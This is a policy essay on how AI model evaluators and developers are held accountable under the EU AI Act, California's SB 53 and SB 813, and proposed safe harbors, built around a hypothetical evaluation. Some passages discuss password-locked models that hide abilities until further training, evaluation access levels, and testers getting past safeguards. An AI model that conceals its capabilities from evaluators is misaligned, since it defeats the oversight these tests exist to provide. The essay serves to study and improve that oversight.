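Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in its 1978 Kalkar decision, about a nuclear reactor, when it compared several legal standards for technology. If the law refers to generally accepted rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners do, but the standard lags behind progress. If it refers to the state of the art, the standard keeps up better, but officials and judges must take sides in disputes between engineers.

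Suppose Tamarind tests a model using only prompts, and the regulator thinks it should also have trained the model further. An experiment on a password-locked model could help settle the disagreement. If prompts recover much less of that model's hidden ability than further training does, prompts alone are not the state of the art for that kind of task. The UK institute's token-budget curves offer similar evidence about token limits.

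Experiments like these can compare only known methods. Developers may have better elicitation techniques than the ones they publish, and outside evaluators cannot use techniques they don't know about.

The code also relaxes the standard in places. A developer may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, though few tests could do this for a leading model. If a developer can show that an approach using fewer resources is at least as safe, the code treats it as an advance in the state of the art.

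For now, developers make many of the important choices themselves. They write the misuse scenarios, set the level of risk they will accept and decide when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the regulator is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that developers do not have to disclose that these were choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

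Under such a scheme, Tamarind might have had to explain why testing stopped with $15,000 unspent, which would be better than a blank entry. But careless testers could copy acceptable-sounding reasons from a public list, unless someone checked the reasons against the transcripts.

### How much access is enough?

The code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access and match each to a standard mentioned in the code.

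| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes from a helpful-only version | Minimal information, such as yes-or-no statements about its own tests | Best practice |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model on their own data and see some of its internal signals | Substantial information, such as its test methods and sample sizes | State of the art |
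| AL3, "white-box" | Examine and alter the model's internal workings, and train it in more ways | Comprehensive information, including full test reports and transcripts | More innovative |

The difference between the first two access levels can change a test's conclusion. A tester with AL1 access would have missed the hidden programming skill in *The Elicitation Game*, because only further training could restore it.

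Deeper access has risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and design. Leaked records of how testers got around the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving testers temporary accounts and doing the most sensitive work on site.

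Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less to test it, compared with the code's 20 business days. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators are no longer testing the version that gets released.

Access has changed since the paper appeared in January 2026, and METR's employee-like access at Anthropic does not fit neatly into any one level. For its review of the August risk report, METR had close to AL3 information without needing AL3 model access. It therefore makes more sense to set requirements for information and model access separately, based on the question an evaluator has to answer.

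The European Commission is now considering what to expect of embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period. Its *Call for participants* of November 27 invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art. Topics include what evaluators should see, when a developer may delay or redact their findings, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. The Commission particularly welcomes people who have done embedded evaluations. They know the most about the work, but there are few of them, and their organizations could gain from a rule that required more of it.

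In practice, the Commission is working out where to draw the line with help from a small group of experts. If a developer challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice could make the final decision.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The testing duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, gained the power to demand documents, test models and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

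Such a fine is large compared with the cost of testing, but not always compared with the sales lost by delaying a release. Suppose Tamarind has a turnover of €1 billion, so the maximum fine is €30 million. Skipping €30,000 of elicitation loses money on average if it raises the chance of that fine by more than 0.1 percentage points. If proper testing would also delay the release and cost €20 million in sales, skipping it loses money on average only if it raises the chance of the fine by at least 67 percentage points.

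The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative, but the requests show that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

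In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several nonprofits warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about test results.

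By requesting documents, the Commission could learn that Pell never explained why it stopped, but not what twelve longer attacks would have achieved. To learn that, the Commission would have to test the model itself under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

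The Commission may request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the computers that host it. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. When the regulation was a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that spelling out such forms of access would help the Commission detect systemic risks. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, but a developer that refuses the Commission access can face a fine.

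The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's tests. This stops the developer from learning which questions the Commission asks and preparing the next model for them. But a developer's token records are one of the few independent checks on how many attempts an evaluator made. Logging only the number of tokens, and not the text, would preserve most of that check while revealing much less about the tests.

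The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban could exclude most of the people able to do the work, because the field is so small.

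The Commission's testing powers under the AI Act are less useful than random checks for catching routine carelessness. The Commission can test a model to check compliance when a developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer whose paperwork looks complete may therefore never be tested, whereas Gujarat's auditors faced random checks.

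The regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Requests for information and other steps in an investigation restart this period, up to a limit of about ten years. A developer could therefore have to defend a 2026 test in 2031, when much better methods will probably exist. Dated records of which methods were available in 2026 would help both the developer and the Commission. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings.

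### A score for evaluators

The AI Office also wants to grade the evaluators that developers hire. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations at an online workshop on July 15 and published a report on October 21. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the proposed system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants were broadly positive but suggested clearer scoring and criteria for financial and management independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

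Financial independence is difficult to score. If Tamarind's $300,000 is Pell's only income this year, Pell depends on Tamarind. If Pell has ten such contracts with ten developers, it doesn't depend on any one of them, but it still depends on the industry. The code's definition of independence covers only dependence on the developer whose model is being tested. The rules for the Commission's own experts come closer to covering both kinds, because they also cover contracts with other developers.

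The rules for evaluators who work for developers are separate from the rules for experts whom the European Commission appoints. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which announced the July workshop, excludes those experts. An evaluator could therefore be independent enough to work for a developer but not for the Commission.

A score would describe Pell rather than Pell's work on Tamarind-5, so it could stop Tamarind from hiring someone incompetent but would not show how hard the team had searched. If the score depended heavily on past evaluations, it could also keep out new evaluators, who are badly needed. One remedy would be to let newcomers earn points by finding hidden abilities in practice models.

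### California's SB 53

California relies more on disclosure. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and use outside testers. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

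The law does not require outside testing. A developer may lawfully disclose that no outside evaluator took part, as long as that is true. The law also sets no minimum for time, access or elicitation. Each developer writes its own standard, so a cautious company that promises a great deal takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Publishing the standards helps somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare what developers promise.

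The ban on misleading statements may have more effect on how developers report test results. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Tamarind published Pell's finding of "no evidence" after cutting two paragraphs from the report. If those paragraphs described the two attacks that ran out of tokens, Tamarind might have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

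The law lets developers redact the required documents to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law requires the developer's summary, not the evaluator's report, so Tamarind could probably cut Pell's two paragraphs before writing its summary without having to disclose the cut.

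SB 53 also covers fewer dangers than the EU code. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so it probably excludes attacks by criminals who used Tamarind-5 as a tool and directed it throughout. The EU code covers models that make large cyberattacks easier for people.

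Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but Pell's testers are unlikely to qualify because they work for Pell.

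### State laws for evaluators

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two bills that deal directly with evaluators. The first, SB 813, is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under it, the state's Government Operations Agency will oversee a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. These organizations will need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

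The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, unless they set a different date.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further. A California State Assembly analysis describes one that would have created a commission to set minimum and advanced standards and to write procedures for suspending auditors. Another could have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

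How much SB 813 improves testing will depend on what the agency accepts as a credible method. If the agency looks only at written procedures, Pell could qualify with a good manual. If it reads a sample of past evaluations, it could ask about the third week. The system is voluntary, so few evaluators might apply if the agency is strict, unless developers or their customers start to insist on approved evaluators.

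### New York, Illinois and the federal government

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315), according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Carnegie describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is less developed, and Carnegie concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

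| Law | Who is bound | Method or result | What they must record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developers | Method: state-of-the-art testing | Tests that attack the model; under the code, also their risk assessments and safeguards | AI Office |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | Developers, and experts the Commission appoints | Method: access and independence | Experts' declarations of interest | European Commission |
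| California's SB 53 | Developers | Method, which the developer sets for itself | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, extent of outside testing | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers | Broadly similar to SB 53 | Broadly similar to SB 53 | State authorities |
| California's SB 813 | Evaluators that choose to take part | Method: expertise, credible methods, independence | Depends on how the state implements the law | Government Operations Agency |
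| California's AB 1405 | AI auditors | Conduct: independence, transparency, integrity | Entry in the state registry | State of California |

The EU and California rules regulate access, methods, independence and honesty, and none of them penalizes an evaluator simply because its verdict proves wrong. Lawmakers there have in effect chosen process accountability. But the most detailed rules about method apply to developers, while the rules for evaluators mostly concern who they are and whom they depend on.

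Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress displaces them or a court strikes them down. In November 2026, Carnegie's report described the federal government as still working out how to govern advanced AI, and suggested that it could learn from California's experience. SB 53 overrides local rules, so a city such as San Francisco cannot set stricter testing duties for catastrophic risk.

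## Should evaluators who follow a published standard be protected from liability?

A vague duty of care can lead evaluators to test too much or too little. Lawmakers could replace it with a safe harbor, a rule that protects evaluators from liability if they followed a stated standard. If Pell had followed such a standard when it tested Tamarind-5, the hospital whose network was shut down by criminals could not win damages from Pell, even if a longer search would have found the attack.

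The same term also describes proposals to protect developers and independent researchers. These proposals would block different lawsuits, and an argument for one often doesn't apply to another.

| Who gets protection | How they earn it | Whose claims it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Follow a published testing standard | People harmed by a danger the evaluator missed |
| Developers | Have a model certified | People harmed by the model |
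| Good-faith researchers | Probe a model without permission, but follow rules for reporting what they find | The developer |

Developers' terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a flaw, and a developer can close a researcher's account or sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise to do neither when researchers act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. FAS, a science policy group, has proposed that Congress create a safe harbor for this research.

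Protecting researchers poses little risk to the public. Nobody relies on an uninvited researcher's failure to find a danger, so the protection doesn't make any reassuring verdict less reliable. Protecting researchers could also expose poor evaluations. If an outsider got past the safeguards on the released Tamarind-5 and made it take over a test network, everyone would learn that Pell had missed something. The main difficulty is that criminals could also claim to be researchers.

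Pell already has the developer's permission, so it would want protection from lawsuits by people harmed after its reassuring verdict. NTIA, an American government agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability. Its *Liability rules and standards* reports that several commenters wanted a safe harbor for researchers and perhaps for some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause. Business groups have asked for auditors to face more liability. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups wanted rules that would expose AI auditors to legal consequences for negligence, according to a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

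### A liability curve that falls to zero

In the earlier example of a vague standard, $200,000 of elicitation was best for society. The evaluator spent $300,000 when the standard was slightly vague and $100,000 when it was very vague. A safe harbor can correct both errors. Let *x* be the evaluator's spending, *H*(*x*) the expected harm that remains, and *s* the spending that the standard requires. If an evaluator below the standard has to pay for all the harm, its expected liability is

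*L*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) if *x* < *s*, and 0 if *x* ≥ *s*

The evaluator chooses the spending that minimizes *x* + *L*(*x*). With the same figures for harm as before, it spends exactly what the standard requires:

| Standard | Evaluator's cost | Expected harm to others | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
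| $300,000 | $300,000 | $230,000 | $530,000 |

If the regulator sets the standard at $200,000, the evaluator does the right amount of work. Hindsight also matters less, because a jury decides only whether the evaluator met the standard.

But the regulator sets the standard before anyone has tested the model. Suppose Pell has already met the standard when the testers notice that two attacks nearly succeeded. Another $20,000 of work would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. An evaluator that had to pay for the harm would do the work, but a protected one would have no financial reason to, because it would spend $20,000 and save nothing.

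A safe harbor also gives evaluators a reason to want a weak standard. Cutting the required spending from $200,000 to $100,000 per model saves them $100,000 and costs everyone else $150,000. Over fifty evaluations a year, evaluators gain $5 million and the public loses $7.5 million. Evaluators can send someone to every meeting about the standard, but future victims can't because they don't yet know who they are. Without a safe harbor, evaluators would gain less from a weak standard, because a court could still find them negligent for doing only what it required.

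Even more money is at stake if certification protects developers from liability. Suppose certification would save Tamarind $5 million in expected lawsuit costs, and a strict certifier has a 50% chance of approving Tamarind-5 while a lenient one has a 90% chance. The lenient certifier is then worth $2 million more to Tamarind, nearly seven times Pell's whole fee.

For small evaluators, protection from liability may be worth too little to change how they work. Pell has $2 million in assets. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and an 80% chance that Pell would miss the danger, its expected loss in court is at most $16,000, less than the $30,000 that a proper third week would cost. A safe harbor rewards only evaluators that could lose a lot in a lawsuit, so it might have to be combined with compulsory insurance.

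### What happened when doctors had a safe harbor

Maine tried this kind of protection in medicine from 1992 to 1999. Doctors in a few specialties, including anesthesiology and emergency medicine, could defend themselves by showing that they had followed state-approved guidelines. Patients could not use the guidelines against a doctor who hadn't raised them first. The state's insurance bureau found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums, and doctors reportedly used the defense only once.

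Allen Kachalia and colleagues later reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and asked how each would have ended under a safe harbor. The safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the provider's favor in about 1% of them. A guideline protects a doctor only if it covers the disputed decision and the doctor followed it. They concluded that patients might benefit more than providers, if the safe harbor led more doctors to follow good guidelines.

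There is better evidence that a legal standard can change what doctors do. Michael Frakes studied states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. Local treatment rates moved 30–50% of the way toward the national average, including in places that had been above it. A standard can therefore lead people who were exceeding it to do less, as well as lead those who fell short to do more. But Frakes measured how often doctors used treatments such as cesarean sections, and using them more often isn't necessarily more careful.

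Medical guidelines can draw on trials that show which treatments work, but AI testing has little comparable evidence. No one could repeat the Oregon study for AI evaluators, because there are no closed claims to review. A regulator could instead give evaluators models with known hidden abilities and measure how often teams that met the proposed standard found them. If teams that followed the standard carefully still usually missed the abilities, the standard would be a poor basis for legal protection.

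### How California's liability shield disappeared

California's SB 813, which now sets up a voluntary system for verifying AI models, began as a safe harbor for developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes the March 2025 version, under which private organizations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used certification as an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the victim proves negligence. The defense would have excluded only intentional misconduct.

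The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer.

The bill's author then agreed to a weaker version. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise. The bill stalled that year. By January 2026, its provisions, as listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis *SB 813* (2026), no longer included any presumption.

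| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | No special effect listed |
| Enacted September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence |

The final wording came from an Assembly committee amendment in July and no longer includes a liability shield. Under the enacted text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The law also doesn't make anyone liable solely for departing from a standard. The state has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria, so it may be some time before a court considers such an audit.

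The clause covers lawsuits over the development, modification or use of an AI system. The hospital would be suing Pell over a careless test, so the clause might not apply. Even if it doesn't, Pell could offer its compliance as ordinary evidence of care, and the hospital would have to show why any departure from the standard was careless.

### Fathom and its critics

Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care in exchange for protection from some legal risk. The public would then face less risk than under ordinary industry practice. Fathom also argues that expert bodies can update standards faster than regulations can change. Another possible benefit, described in ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), is that companies with immunity have less reason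 to hide how they work.

The Judiciary Committee's staff expected the shield to weaken safety. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to look for risks beyond the minimum requirements. Certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to win them. A company using a certified model would have a reason not to examine it, because ignorance would help the company show that it had not caused harm intentionally. The staff also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

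The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. The shield would therefore matter most when the standard was bad, and victims would bear the losses. This is a strong objection to complete immunity. Fathom's best reply is that developers also want to avoid long trials and juries influenced by hindsight, and may not volunteer for strict testing without some certainty in return. After the presumption was removed, TechNet complained that the bill lacked clear incentives, though it had also opposed the version with the shield.

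LawAI, a legal research institute, considers safe harbors for AI companies risky while both the dangers and the value of the precautions remain uncertain. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns more broadly in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), also from CDT, adds that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very hard. A standard built from unreliable tests could give a developer legal certainty without making the public much safer.

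Other lawmakers are still considering proposals to limit or expand AI developers' liability. A federal Senate bill on congress.wiki would give developers conditional immunity from civil liability for some errors. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, Representative Lori Trahan's proposal to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### Could a rebuttable presumption preserve the incentive?

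A presumption is a compromise between immunity and ordinary negligence law, but its effect depends on what a plaintiff must show to overcome it. Plaintiffs suing for negligence already have to prove carelessness. California's May 2025 version, which contrary evidence could overcome, might therefore have changed little except the order in which the two sides argue.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, is much more protective. If a licensed organization has verified a model for the risk that caused an injury, the court presumes that the defendant isn't liable. The victim must show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the defendant committed misconduct listed in the bill and that this caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier and failing to disclose newly identified risks, but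 not ordinary carelessness.

Under this bill, Tamarind would risk losing its protection if it knew that two attacks had nearly succeeded and hid this from the verifier. But a developer that never looked closely would have no new risks to disclose. The presumption also extends beyond developers, so a verifier sued by an injured person might be able to claim protection based on its own careless approval. Fathom testified in favor of the bill in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026).

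The liability curve can be used to estimate how often courts must set the presumption aside to give evaluators a reason to exceed the standard. Suppose the standard requires $100,000 of elicitation, but the best amount is $200,000. If courts never penalize an evaluator that spends $200,000, the extra $100,000 is worth spending only if stopping at the standard adds at least that much expected liability. The remaining harm at the standard is $450,000, so courts would have to set the presumption aside in more than about 22% of cases. If judges set it aside only in extreme cases, evaluators would treat it as immunity.

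### Standards that expire

A standard that was demanding when experts wrote it can soon become easy to meet. The 2025 versions of SB 813 approved certifiers for three years at a time and let the attorney general revoke an approval if technology made the certifier's methods obsolete. Three years is a long time in AI testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July 2026, failed every run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but its successors were reliably breaking in by November. A standard that let evaluators stop testing after one generation of models failed could be out of date within months.

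Evaluators' protection from liability could expire automatically after, say, six months unless the regulator renewed the standard. Evaluators would then have a reason to help update it, since they would lose their protection if the update were late. This would keep the standard from becoming outdated, but evaluators would still prefer an easy standard and could lobby for one. Frequent revisions would also favor large evaluators, which can more easily keep up with them.

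Ohio's bill would let verifiers change their methods as soon as they notify the attorney general, who would have six months to object. A verifier could adopt a better elicitation technique immediately, but it could also weaken its tests and approve several models before anyone stopped it. The bill could instead allow stricter methods immediately and require prior approval for weaker ones, though people may disagree about which methods are stricter.

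The relevant date should differ for evaluators and developers. For an evaluator, it should be the day the evaluator signed the report, so that later discoveries don't count against it. For a developer, it can be later, because a developer can retest or withdraw its model at any time. Both 2025 versions of SB 813 required the certification to be valid when the injury happened, which would have given developers a reason to keep it current.

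### Protecting the choice of search, but not the failure to search

A safe harbor could also let evaluators use their own judgment but require evidence that they did so. American courts treat company directors similarly. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually refuse to second-guess a decision that turned out badly if the directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

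For an evaluator, the conditions might include:

- completing the standard's routine checks, such as confirming that the model's tools work
- reserving part of the budget for open-ended search, and using it
- keeping every transcript and accounting for all attempts
- explaining any near-successes and the reason for stopping

An evaluator that met these conditions could choose an unusual method without fearing that a jury would later prefer another. It would lose protection if it concealed results or ignored obvious warning signs.

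This would reduce the problem of the flat liability curve, because the evaluator would have to investigate a near-success or explain why it hadn't. Some vagueness would remain, because someone would still have to decide whether an explanation was good enough and whether the search was real. A careless team could fill the reserved hours with minor variations on the same attack. The regulator could have experts read the file soon after the report and grant protection only if it passed. That would cost more than accepting a certificate, but evaluators would know whether they were protected, and hindsight would not affect the decision.

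Pell, which left its reason for stopping blank, would fail such a review.
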